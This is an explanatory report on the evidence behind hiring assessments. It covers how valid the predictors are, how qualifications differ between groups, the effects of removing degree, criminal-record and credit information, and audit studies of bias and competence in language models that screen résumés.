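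The average validity of this biodata method is 0.38, compared with 0.22 when experts choose the weights. This is probably the best older evidence that a computer could learn to score a person's history well. Commercial résumé screeners may not reach 0.38, however, because many learn from past hiring decisions, while biodata developers use job performance as the target. Applicants also choose what to put on a résumé, and some do this better than others, whereas everyone answers the same biodata questions.

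Another weakness the method shares with machine learning is that it gives weight to any answer that predicts performance in the sample, even one with no sensible connection to the job. Commuting distance could earn a weight this way, for example. Someone has to read the questions and remove any the employer couldn't defend, which is feasible with 100 questions but much harder with 50,000 terms.

### Supervisors' ratings as the measure of performance

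Most validity estimates measure how well a predictor matches supervisors' ratings of employees. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that divides the variation in these ratings by source. Only about 20% to 30% of the variation comes from the person rated. Much of the rest comes from the supervisor, who may be generally strict or lenient, or may like one employee more than another.

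They argue that an uncorrected validity of 0.20 is better than it looks. It accounts for only 4% of the variation in ratings, but no test of an applicant can predict the moods of a future supervisor. If a quarter of the variation is due to the employee, the test accounts for 4 of those 25 percentage points, or 16% of what it could predict.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that, by the same argument, lower ratings caused by a bias that all the supervisors share against a group count as part of the variation due to the employee. The shared bias also makes the supervisors agree more, so their ratings look more reliable. Comparing their ratings therefore does not reveal the bias.

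A small calculation shows how such a bias can make a useless feature look valid. Take two groups of equal size who do the job equally well, and suppose that supervisors rate group B 0.3 standard deviations too low. A feature has nothing to do with performance, but group A scores 0.49 standard deviations higher on it, the same gap as for years of experience. The correlation between the feature and the ratings is then

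r = (0.49 × 0.3 ÷ 4) ÷ √((1 + 0.49² ÷ 4) × (1 + 0.3² ÷ 4)) = 0.035

This false correlation is half as large as the validity of years of experience. It would be smaller if group B made up only a small part of the workforce. An error of this size hardly matters for a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, but it could account for much of the apparent validity of a weak feature with a large group difference. Biased ratings can therefore most inflate the apparent validity of the features that software reads most easily.

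Objective measures avoid some of these problems but have others. For example, a salesperson's revenue depends partly on which customers the manager assigns. An employer can at least check whether a feature predicts both ratings and output, and whether it does so within each group. In the calculation above, the correlation within each group would be zero.

### Validation of machine-learned scores

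Evidence about AI assessments is newer and much more limited. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies from leading journals, some of which he co-authored. The earliest is from 2016. He concludes that the studies are enough to justify using machine learning in hiring.

Several studies measured job performance. Sajjadiani and colleagues scored teachers' job applications and predicted their later performance and whether they left. Koenig and colleagues scored written and spoken answers to assessment questions in several industries, and Liff and colleagues scored recorded video interviews of call-centre and maintenance staff. Campion puts the typical validity at about 0.20 before correction, similar to mental ability tests, and 0.40 after correction.

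The uncorrected 0.20 is more informative than the corrected 0.40. Campion takes the 0.40 from a 2007 article on older tests, which predates the criticism of how researchers corrected for range restriction. Correcting 0.20 only for unreliable ratings gives 0.26. That would still be useful, and far better than counting years of experience, but it is well below the average for structured interviews.

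Other studies show only that software's scores agree with people's. In a 2016 study, Campion and colleagues trained a program to score applications, and its scores matched those of trained assessors about as closely as the assessors' scores matched one another. The employer saved about $200,000 a year in assessors' time. This agreement shows that a program can replace the assessors, but if they overvalue elite colleges, its scores will too. Several programs can also estimate personality from what people write or say, but the studies compared these estimates with personality questionnaires, not with performance at work.

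Campion reports that machine learning did not increase adverse impact in these studies and sometimes reduced it slightly. Training models to reduce group differences shrank them slightly but also slightly reduced validity. In the most encouraging study, which he co-wrote, scoring applicants' descriptions of their past experience both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact. He knows of no other published study that achieved both, so other employers may not get the same result.

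Campion writes that machine learning cannot be subjective, but he accepts that a model trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. He proposes that researchers presume past data to be unbiased until someone proves otherwise. This presumption seems too generous, because biased supervisors can agree closely with one another, and an employer that has only their ratings may be unable to prove the bias.

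Employers are adopting new kinds of scoring faster than researchers can validate them. In March 2026, *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* still described AI scoring of written answers in management simulations as largely unexplored. Campion leaves open whether general-purpose language models can score applicants as well as models built for one employer, and how valid any of these scores will remain once applicants use language models to write their answers.

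## Group differences in qualifications and the effect of dropping requirements

In October 2026, about 46% of people aged 25 and over in the American labour force had at least a bachelor's degree, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics counts. A filter that requires a degree therefore rejects more than half of them. The difference in rejection rates varies with the groups compared, and the more privileged group does not always have the lower rate.

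### Degrees by race, sex and age

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual counts for 2023, broken down by education and race. The last column shows each group's pass rate divided by that of Asian workers, who have the highest rate, as if the whole labour force had applied for one job.

| Group | Adults with a degree | Labour force with a degree | Impact ratio of a degree filter |
|---|---|---|---|
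| Asian | 61% | 68% | 1.00 |
| White | 39% | 44% | 0.65 |
| Black | 30% | 36% | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 22% | 25% | 0.37 |

The share of black workers with a degree is 0.81 times the share of white workers, but among all adults the ratio is 0.77. The first figure is above the four-fifths threshold and the second is below it, so an employer and its critics could reach opposite conclusions from correct figures in the same survey. *Three in Ten Black Americans Over Age 25 Hold a Bachelor’s Degree*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, gives census figures for 2024 of 29.6% for black adults and 38.6% for white adults, so little had changed. Black workers were slightly more likely than white workers to have a high-school diploma in 2023 (95% compared with 93%), while 80% of Hispanic workers had one.

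Neither ratio describes the people who apply for a particular job. Applicants to a hospital laboratory and to a warehouse differ from the labour force and from each other. A degree requirement also changes who applies, because many people without a degree will not answer an advertisement that asks for one. If nobody without a degree applied, every applicant would have one, every group would pass the filter at the same rate, and the employer's records would show no adverse impact.

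A degree filter favours women. Employed men were more likely than employed women to have a degree until the early 2000s, but women overtook them in 2005. By 2025 the shares were 49.6% for women and 41.7% for men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Higher share of employed women than men held a bachelor's degree* (2026). That gives men an impact ratio of 0.84.

The filter also favours younger people, though less than population figures suggest. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that 42.8% of people aged 25 to 39 have a degree, compared with 34.2% of those aged 55 and over. But graduates tend to keep working longer. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2025, 34% of people aged 65 and over had a degree, but 43% of those still in the labour force did, close to the 46% among workers aged 25 to 54.

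Much of the difference between the sexes starts at the end of high school. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 69.5% of the young women who finished high school in 2024 were in college that October, compared with 55.4% of the young men. The rates were 62.2% for white graduates and 59.2% for black graduates. This three-point racial gap in enrolment cannot explain all of a nine-point gap in degrees. Most of the rest probably comes from students who start college and do not finish, and from older generations who had less chance to go.

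### Field of study

Requiring a bachelor's degree in any subject favours women in the United States, but requiring a particular subject can favour men. Women earned nearly 60% of American bachelor's degrees in 2021–22 but only a little over a fifth of those in computer science, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. A female graduate is therefore only about a fifth as likely as a male graduate to have a computer science degree, so an employer that insists on one when hiring programmers strongly favours men.

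This difference arises because people sort into different subjects, a process that begins years before they apply for a job. School courses, students' expectations of workplaces and stereotypes about who is good at mathematics all play a part. People disagree about how much of this sorting is free choice, and as the Berkeley example showed, their view affects whether they accept the feature as fair.

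Degree subjects also differ by race. In 2022 black people made up 8.1% of American adults with degrees, but 16.2% of those with degrees in social work and 15.5% of those with degrees in criminal justice and fire protection, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Racial Disparities in Representation and Earnings Among Americans With Bachelor's Degrees*. The scores of a model that rewards some subjects over others will therefore carry some information about race, even among graduates.

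### Experience and career gaps

Experience correlates with age mostly because it takes time to accumulate. Someone who starts work at 22 cannot have ten years of experience before 32. Official data on total experience are scarce, but the federal survey *Employee Tenure in 2024* measures how long people have been with their current employer. Median tenure was 9.6 years for workers aged 55 to 64 and 2.7 years for those aged 25 to 34. It was also longer for men (4.2 years) than for women (3.6), and time out of work for caring is one likely reason.

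No official survey counts gaps on résumés, so the best evidence is who is out of the labour force at a given time. According to the federal series *Employment Characteristics of Families*, about three-quarters of American mothers with children under 18 are working or looking for work, compared with well over 90% of fathers. The difference between the sexes is larger among people with less education. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023, 77% of male and 70% of female college graduates were in the labour force, compared with 66% of men and 47% of women who had only finished high school. These figures include retired people, but they suggest that penalising gaps would hurt women most in jobs that don't require a degree.

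The difference is larger for disability. In 2024, about 37% of working-age Americans with a disability had a job, compared with about 75% of those without a disability, according to the federal *Persons with a Disability*. Illness and treatment interrupt careers, and employers' reluctance to hire disabled people makes the interruptions longer. These figures overstate the difference among applicants, because some people without jobs are not looking for one.

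### Listed skills

The skills listed on a résumé depend on what applicants know and what they choose to write down. In *Missing Women in Tech*, Murciano-Goroff (2022) separated the two by comparing software engineers' résumés on a recruiting platform with records of the code they had written. Among engineers who had used a programming language before, women were about 11% less likely than men to list it. A keyword filter that required the language would therefore reject some women who had used it.

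This is biased measurement in the sense used earlier, and it is unusually easy to correct. Instead of searching for words that some applicants leave out, an employer could ask every applicant the same question about each language or give them a short coding test.

### Inferring sex from a résumé without a name

Individually, these differences are all modest or at least partial, but a model can learn a good deal from them in combination. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured how much, using 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms who had stated their sex.

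Men and women apply for different jobs, which would make their résumés too easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same level of degree, the same broad field, similar skills and job titles, and a difference of at most two years' experience. This left 174,000 pairs. They then trained models to distinguish the men's résumés from the women's, removing more and more of the text.

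The measure used here, the AUROC, is the probability that a model, given the résumés of a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man, rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Removed from the résumé | Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
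| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

Removing the name lowered the score much less than one might expect. Replacing the word-count model with a language model, which can also use style and context, raised the score from 0.75 to 0.82, undoing most of the effect of the deletions. The study's language model, BigBird, is very small by current standards, so a modern one might score higher.

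Words that suggested a man included "scout", "forklift" and "sergeant", while "ballet", "receptionist" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, suggested a woman. Ballet is irrelevant to an IT job, but "forklift" and "receptionist" describe work that people have done. An employer that deletes these two words loses evidence of experience as well as clues to the applicant's sex.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could delete enough of the words that most revealed an applicant's sex to reduce the AUROC for predicting sex to about 0.7 before the screening model got worse. Much of what reveals sex is therefore useless for predicting callbacks and can be removed. However, they didn't retrain the model that predicted sex after deleting the words, and a retrained model might have found other clues. The study also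 doesn't show whether the deleted words help to predict good work, because the screening model predicted only callbacks.

Recommendation letters also contain clues to an applicant's sex. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examined letters for a medical residency programme after changing every name and pronoun to a female one. Models still identified the applicant's sex with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the researchers masked the most telling words. These predictions are weak evidence about any one applicant, but applicants cannot edit a recommendation letter as they can a résumé.

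Names that are hidden from recruiters but kept in the system can still be used to infer sex. In September 2021 the Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and sex and removed names and photographs from its search results. For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), researchers could still label most of these users as male or female from their first names, using a table built from about 600,000 earlier users who had given their sex. They needed the labels to check the site for bias, but anyone with the same table could use such labels to discriminate.

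### The same degree under different names

Employers who can infer an applicant's race or sex can also value the same qualification differently depending on who holds it. Researchers test this with audit studies, sending employers applications from invented people who differ only in chosen respects and counting the replies.

For *Discrimination in the credential society*, Gaddis sent about 1,000 applications to advertised jobs across the United States in 2011, varying the applicant's race and college. The first name suggested either a black applicant, such as DaQuan, or a white applicant, such as Charlie. Each applicant had a degree from an elite university (Harvard, Stanford or Duke) or from a less selective state university in the same part of the country. The table shows the share of applications that received a reply.

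| | Elite university | Less selective university |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Black name | 12.9% | 6.5% |

Black applicants from elite universities did only slightly better than white applicants from much less selective ones. The impact ratio was 0.74 among elite graduates and 0.57 among graduates of the less selective universities.

An elite degree raised the response rate by about six percentage points for both groups, which doubled black applicants' chances of a reply but did not remove their disadvantage. Employers who replied to black applicants were also offering about $3,000 a year less than those who replied to white applicants, a larger gap than the $2,600 between elite graduates and the rest.

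The applications were otherwise equivalent, so differences in schooling or skill cannot explain the gap, which is the design's great strength. Its main weakness is that first names can suggest social class as well as race. An audit study can show that employers treat equal paper qualifications unequally, but because the applicants are fictitious, it cannot show whether elite graduates would have done the work better. A model trained on the replies to Gaddis's applications, and able to infer race from the rest of the résumé, would learn that a state university degree is worth nearly twice as much to a white applicant.

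In a much larger audit, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for jobs suited to new graduates. In the model they developed to explain the callbacks, discrimination increases as more of the hiring decision rests on subjective judgement rather than facts the employer can verify. If the model is right, removing a verifiable qualification could make discrimination worse by leaving more to judgement.

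### What happened when employers dropped degree requirements

Since about 2014, and especially during the labour shortages after the pandemic, many American employers have removed degree requirements from their job advertisements. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* reports a 2026 survey of 2,000 employers for the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, in which 23% said they had done so for some jobs in the past three years and another 20% said they were in the process.

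There were good reasons to think the degree requirement was often unnecessary. Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* that 82% of American graduates work in occupations where at least 10% of workers have no bachelor's degree, and 49% work in occupations where at least 30% have none.

Hiring has changed much less than job advertisements have. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) identified 11,300 roles at large firms that had dropped a degree requirement, where a role means one occupation at one employer. They used a database of 65 million workers' career histories to compare who took those jobs before and after the change. The share of new hires without a degree in these roles rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6% of all roles had dropped the requirement,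 so they estimate that the change created about 97,000 openings for people without degrees in 2023, fewer than one in 700 of that year's 77 million hires.

The average covers three groups of firms. At 37% of firms, including Walmart and General Motors, the number of hires without degrees rose by nearly a fifth and remained higher. Another 45%, including Oracle and Bank of America, changed their job advertisements but hired much as before. The remaining 18%, including Nike and Delta Air Lines, hired more people without degrees at first but did not sustain the increase.

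Sigelman and colleagues think hiring managers still use the degree as a shortcut when they compare candidates. This is plausible, since the degree remains on the résumé whether or not the advertisement asks for it. They also note that the firms where nothing changed already hired somewhat more people without degrees, so some may have had little room to improve. The study compares the same roles before and after the requirement was dropped, while the labour market was also changing. Some of the 3.5 points may therefore reflect a shortage of graduates, which would make the policy's effect even smaller.

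At the firms that changed most, workers without degrees were 10 percentage points more likely than their colleagues with degrees to stay for two years. They may have stayed partly because they had fewer other offers.

Later evidence also suggests that dropping degree requirements changes hiring little. Rao, Weathers and Martin (2026), in *Credential Fluency*, examined more than 1,000 large employers and found that removing degree requirements raised the share of hires with a non-degree credential, such as a cloud-computing certificate, by only 2 percentage points. This is not quite the same as the share of hires without degrees, since many people with certificates also have degrees. In LinkedIn data on financial services, reported by Higher Ed Dive, paid listings without a degree requirement grew 354% faster than listings with one, but hires without degrees grew only 6% faster than hires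 with them.

By late 2024, 25 states had committed to removing unnecessary degree requirements from state jobs. Heck and colleagues estimate that the share of state job advertisements asking for a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year the policy was in force. It is harder to establish whether hiring changed as a result. Maryland and Pennsylvania, two of the first states to act, told The Hechinger Report that they track the education of applicants but not of the people they hire.

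Colorado counts the people it hires without degrees, but two accounts of the results disagree. According to The Hechinger Report, the state hired 1,588 people without degrees in 2024 in the job categories concerned, which was 25% of hires and about the same share as in 2023. McKinsey, a consultancy that works with a non-profit campaigning for such policies, reports almost the same number of people but says their share of new hires rose from 36% in January to 54% in December. The two sources are very unlikely to be describing the same set of jobs, because a year in which the share rose from 36% to 54% would not normally average 25%. The comparison with 2023 is the better guide, because hiring in single months can vary with the kind of job being filled.

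None of these studies counted the race of the people hired, and a rough calculation suggests that the effect would be small. In 2023 black workers made up 10.5% of the labour force with a degree and 15.0% of the labour force without one. Suppose an employer hires at random within each of these sets and moves 3.5% of its hires from the first to the second. Then

change in black share of hires = 0.035 × (15.0 − 10.5) = 0.16 percentage points

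The change would be 0.5 points for Hispanic workers, whose shares were 10.3% and 24.5%. An employer that wants a noticeably different workforce would have to change both who may apply and how it chooses among applicants.

These before-and-after comparisons also cannot separate changes in who applies from changes in whom employers choose. A field experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, marked as completed in June 2026, is designed to do so. It randomly shows about 10,000 jobseekers an advertisement that requires a degree, does not mention one, or welcomes other routes to the same skills. About 500 recruiters then rate applicants, with the advertisement's wording and the applicant pool varied independently. If recruiters rate the same person lower when the advertisement requires a degree, the wording affects how they assess applicants as well as any effect it has on who applies.

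### How employers fill in missing information

Employers that drop a degree requirement can still see degrees on résumés. Some laws go further and withhold information about applicants from employers, at least at the first stage of hiring. Employers may then guess the missing information from whatever else they can see, which economists call statistical discrimination.

Suppose that 10% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B have a criminal conviction, and that an employer will interview anyone who is at least 80% likely not to have one. If the application form asks about convictions, the employer interviews 90 of every 100 applicants from A and 75 of every 100 from B, an impact ratio of 0.83. If the law bans the question, the employer knows only that an applicant from A is 90% likely to have no conviction and one from B 75% likely, so it interviews everyone from A and nobody from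 B. For every 100 applicants from each group, the 10 people in A with convictions gain an interview and the 75 people in B without convictions lose one.

Real employers are rarely so mechanical, and a more gradual version of the same reasoning is

estimate = r × signal + (1 − r) × group average

where the signal is what the application shows about the person, on some scale of quality, and r is its reliability, from 0 to 1. Take two applicants whose signal is 60, one from a group that averages 50 and one from a group that averages 45. With r = 0.8 the employer's estimates are 58 and 57. If a law removes the best evidence and r falls to 0.4, they are 54 and 51. The gap between two identical applicants has tripled, although nobody has become more prejudiced.

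Software can make the same guess without anyone intending it, by giving more weight to correlated features, as the model did when its developer removed the group variable.

### Criminal records and "ban the box"

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions on the first application form, which often had a box for applicants with a criminal record to tick. Employers can usually still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would especially help black men, who are more likely to have a record.

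In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in New Jersey and New York City. They sent employers about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men before and after the laws took effect, mostly for entry-level jobs. The men had distinctively black or white names, and some had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about criminal records, so they were unaffected by the laws and served as a comparison group.

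Where employers asked about convictions, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a callback. But white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the employers removed the question, and 43% more afterwards.

This is strong evidence that the employers were using names to guess who had a criminal record, because the applications were random and the gap grew at the firms that lost the information. Agan and Starr think the employers were also guessing badly, overestimating how much conviction rates differ between black and white men. Even accurate guesses would be unfair to black applicants without a record, but exaggerated ones also lead employers to miss good workers.

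The laws' effect on employment, which depends on many steps after a callback, is less certain than the increase in discrimination at the callback stage. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times and estimated that employment among young black men without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected some of the dates and repeated the analysis. They found a similar fall in the national survey that Doleac and Hansen mainly used, but no clear effect in a second, larger survey.

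### Credit checks and employment dates

A credit report records whether a person has paid their debts, and some employers treat it as a sign of reliability. About a dozen American states have restricted this use of credit reports. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, so one would expect the restrictions to help them.

Bartik and Nelson (2016), in *Deleting a Signal*, found the opposite. Comparing states with and without bans, they estimated that a ban lowered the rate at which unemployed black people found jobs by roughly 7% to 15%, and raised by 3 percentage points the rate at which newly hired black workers left or lost their jobs. They argue that a ban's effect depends on how informative the credit report is compared with the employer's other evidence about the same person. If interviewers judge black applicants less accurately, or if fewer black applicants have a contact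 inside the firm, a good credit report may be their best evidence of reliability. The rise in departures supports this explanation because it suggests that employers chose less well without the reports.

*"No More Credit Score"* (Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, 2020) found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But the bans also pushed employers to ask for more education and experience in their advertisements, two requirements that, like credit history, are correlated with group membership. Black jobseekers and people under 22 did relatively worse. Neither study was randomised, and the states that passed bans may have differed in other ways, but both found that black workers did relatively worse.

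Removing information about applicants sometimes helps them, although it can also backfire. Kristal and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, sent 9,022 applications to British employers. Some résumés gave the dates of each job, which made any career gap visible. Others gave only the number of years spent in each job. Résumés without dates drew about 15% more callbacks than dated résumés with a gap, and about 8% more than dated résumés without one. They replaced the dates with information employers valued, which left employers less to guess about.

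The same reasoning supports adding better evidence. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* reports an experiment in which participants chose which of two invented candidates to invite, so a candidate with no advantage had a 50% chance. A company certificate in AI skills raised this to 62% and a university certificate to 61%. AI skills could also make up for conventional disadvantages in the labour market. However, a certificate was not clearly better than claiming the skills without one, and for graphic designers such a claim had almost no effect.

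Invitations do not measure how well applicants would have done the job. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) followed employees at a national retail chain that replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but their share of new hires did not measurably change, and the people hired with the test stayed about 10% longer. The most likely explanation for both results is that managers had already been judging the same qualities informally, so the test made their choices more accurate without further disadvantaging minority applicants.

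## Experiments on language models that read résumés

Researchers auditing human employers must send a separate application for every reply they count. With a language model, they can score the same résumé under hundreds of names in a few minutes, so they can test in detail which qualifications raise the score and whether the effect is the same for everyone.

### Name swaps and factorial designs

Most of these experiments use one of two designs. In a name swap, researchers copy a résumé, change only the name or some other sign of the applicant's group, and compare the model's answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for entry-level jobs at large American companies. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. Each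 of 14 models then answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the black applicant in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names

A name swap cannot show how much a name matters compared with a skill, or whether the skill is worth the same to everyone. A full factorial experiment can. Researchers choose several features, write a résumé for every combination of their values, and have the model score them all. Three levels of experience, two degrees and two sexes, for example, give 12 résumés. Each level of experience appears equally often with each degree and each sex, so the features are uncorrelated and a regression can separate their effects:

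score = a + b × inexperienced + c × woman + d × (inexperienced × woman)

Here b is the change in a man's score if he lacks experience, c is the difference in score between a woman and a man who both have enough experience, and d shows whether inexperience lowers a woman's score more or less than a man's. Swapping the name on one strong résumé estimates only c.

### Skills and experience on a freelance marketplace

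The most detailed factorial study is *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, by five employees of Malt, a large European marketplace for freelancers. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues presented it at the RecSys in HR workshop in September 2025. They generated 10,800 fictional profiles from real profiles of software developers in France and paired each with 16 project descriptions, for 172,800 combinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model that Malt was using, rated the probability of hiring for each combination three times, on a scale from 0 to 10. The instructions were in French and did not mention fairness. The scores averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

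The table shows the largest change each feature made to the score, compared with a European man who met the description in every respect.

| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| A distant programming skill | −0.69 |
| A daily rate off the client's target | −0.52 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
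| Mismatch between part-time and full-time work | −0.09 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Smaller former employer, or a different industry | about −0.05 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 |

A weighted sum of the features reproduced 90% of the variation in scores, so in this test the language model behaved much like the simple scoring formula that older screening tools use. The average effects of sex and ethnic origin were too small to distinguish from zero.

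Hoffmann and colleagues describe the weights as broadly consistent with economic theory, since the model rewards close matches and signs of competence. The validation studies give some reason to doubt this, because the model's heaviest penalty is for too few years of experience, which is among the weakest predictors of performance. Experience may matter more for freelancers than for ordinary employees, since freelancers have to be useful from the first day, but nobody checked the scores against finished projects. The model also gave lower scores to freelancers who charged less than the client offered. Its explanations suggested that a low rate might mean limited experience, although each profile stated the person's experience.

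### How equal averages can hide unequal credit

Suppose that half of each group has enough experience for a job, and that a model gives these scores:

| | Enough experience | Too little | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Group B | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The averages are equal, but experience adds four points to an applicant's score in group A and only two in group B. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7.5, it will interview every experienced applicant from A and nobody from B.

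Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Among developers who matched the project perfectly, a man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points less than one with a European name. But inexperience cost him 0.071 points less. A third of the profiles had too little experience, so these two effects together average

−0.026 + 0.071 ÷ 3 = −0.002

The extra leniency and the small penalty nearly cancel on average, so an audit of average scores would find nothing. But the leniency goes to inexperienced developers, who still lose more than two points and are unlikely to get the work, while the penalty falls on the strongest candidates.

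Other qualifications also carried different weights for different groups. Having no reputation on the platform lowered the scores of men with Arabic names by 0.068 points more than those of men with European names, and having only a bachelor's degree lowered them by a further 0.011 points. Women who matched perfectly scored the same as men, but their scores fell more than men's if they charged too little or came from another industry, and less if they lacked experience or had only a bachelor's degree.

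All of these differences are tiny. A gap of 0.026 is 2% of a standard deviation, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested dozens of such combinations, so some differences may be due to chance. They would mainly affect decisions between near-equal applicants, but a ranking tool makes many such decisions. When the team asked the model to rank three freelancers side by side, names and education gained weight, experience and reputation lost weight, and skill match became by far the most important feature. The appendix prints the same instructions for ranking as for scoring, so it is unclear exactly what the model received.

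The averages also changed when the team repeated the scoring test with web content writers, who are mostly women on Malt. Female profiles scored significantly lower on average, and Arabic male profiles scored slightly higher.

### Whether models can recognise relevant experience

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight free chatbots from mid-2025, first for racial and gender bias and then for competence. He uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" to describe how a system can look unbiased because it barely distinguishes between applicants. For example, a tool that gave every applicant 90 out of 100 would satisfy demographic parity, conditional parity and equal opportunity, but it would not help an employer choose between them.

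For the competence test, Webster removed the names from three résumés and submitted each for three jobs: finance director, personnel manager and head of a fraud division. For the personnel manager job, GPT-4o gave the personnel résumé 83 out of 100, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. He estimated the share of the variation in each system's ratings that came from whether the résumé matched the job. It was 0.79 for GPT-4o, the highest of the 13 systems, and 0.00 for Grok 3.

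Webster then wrote two résumés for the finance job, both describing a career in restaurants and similar work. One was plain, and the other used finance terms in absurd places, such as a mention of overhearing customers talk about working capital. The table compares the points these keywords added with the largest average change for any combination of race and sex when he added names to the original résumés.

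| System | Points added by keywords | Largest change after adding a name |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 0 | −5.3 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0 | −23.8 |
| Grok (Grok 3) | 77 | −4.8 |
| Le Chat (Magistral) | 79.5 | −6.3 |

Grok's results fit Webster's argument best. Adding a name made no difference to its ratings of the finance and personnel résumés, which would count in its favour in a bias audit. But those ratings did not distinguish which résumé suited which job. Grok gave the plain restaurant résumé only 15 points, so it could screen out irrelevant experience when the résumé contained no finance terms. Its errors seem to come more from a reliance on keywords than from a complete inability to assess relevance.

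By contrast, the keywords did not mislead Gemini, but names from every group lowered its rating of the underqualified fraud applicant, by 8 to 24 points compared with the same résumé without a name. Webster's evidence for the Illusion of Neutrality comes mainly from one chatbot and a handful of résumés. His advice to test both competence and bias is still sound, because neither result predicted the other.

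Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested competence on a larger scale in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took 186 real job advertisements and used language models to write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three requirements, or added one to three "preferred" qualifications, so that one résumé in each pair listed everything the other did and more. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of correct choices for five of the nine models.

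| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% |

In most of the errors, the model failed to choose between the candidates, and few models often preferred the weaker one. Still, many applicants for a popular job probably differ by a single qualification, and even the best of these models got one in ten such comparisons wrong. With real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by a further nine percentage points on average.

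The measure that Castleman and colleagues call "validity" shows whether a model can compare a résumé with a job advertisement, and is not a correlation with job performance. If the advertisement asks for ten years of experience that the job does not need, a model passes the test by rewarding that experience.

How an employer asks a model to assess résumés also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models in six ways on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than a pass or fail, and when a model compared two candidates, its choice depended on which one it read first. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that when résumés presented the same competence differently, the models better at picking qualified people did not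 necessarily give stable decisions. Simple keyword matching changed only 4% to 5% of its decisions, but it was worse at picking qualified people than the best language model tested.

### Degrees, college names, languages and career gaps

A degree can raise an applicant's score even when the employer already has better evidence. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applicants for a job as operations manager. Every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, every essential skill and three years of strong performance ratings. The descriptions differed only in whether the applicant had a degree and in their race (black or white), gender (man or woman), age (young or old) and citizenship (Western or non-Western country).

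A degree raised the rating by an average of 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Being black added 1.1 points, being a woman added 0.4, and being old subtracted 0.4. White men without degrees averaged 92.7, the lowest of the eight combinations of race, sex and education, and black women with degrees averaged 3.7 points more. That gap is almost exactly the sum of the effects of race, sex and education, so no extra penalty for white men without degrees is needed to explain it. Nearly all the ratings were high enough to suggest an interview, so the differences would matter only if the employer ranked applicants or set a very high pass mark.

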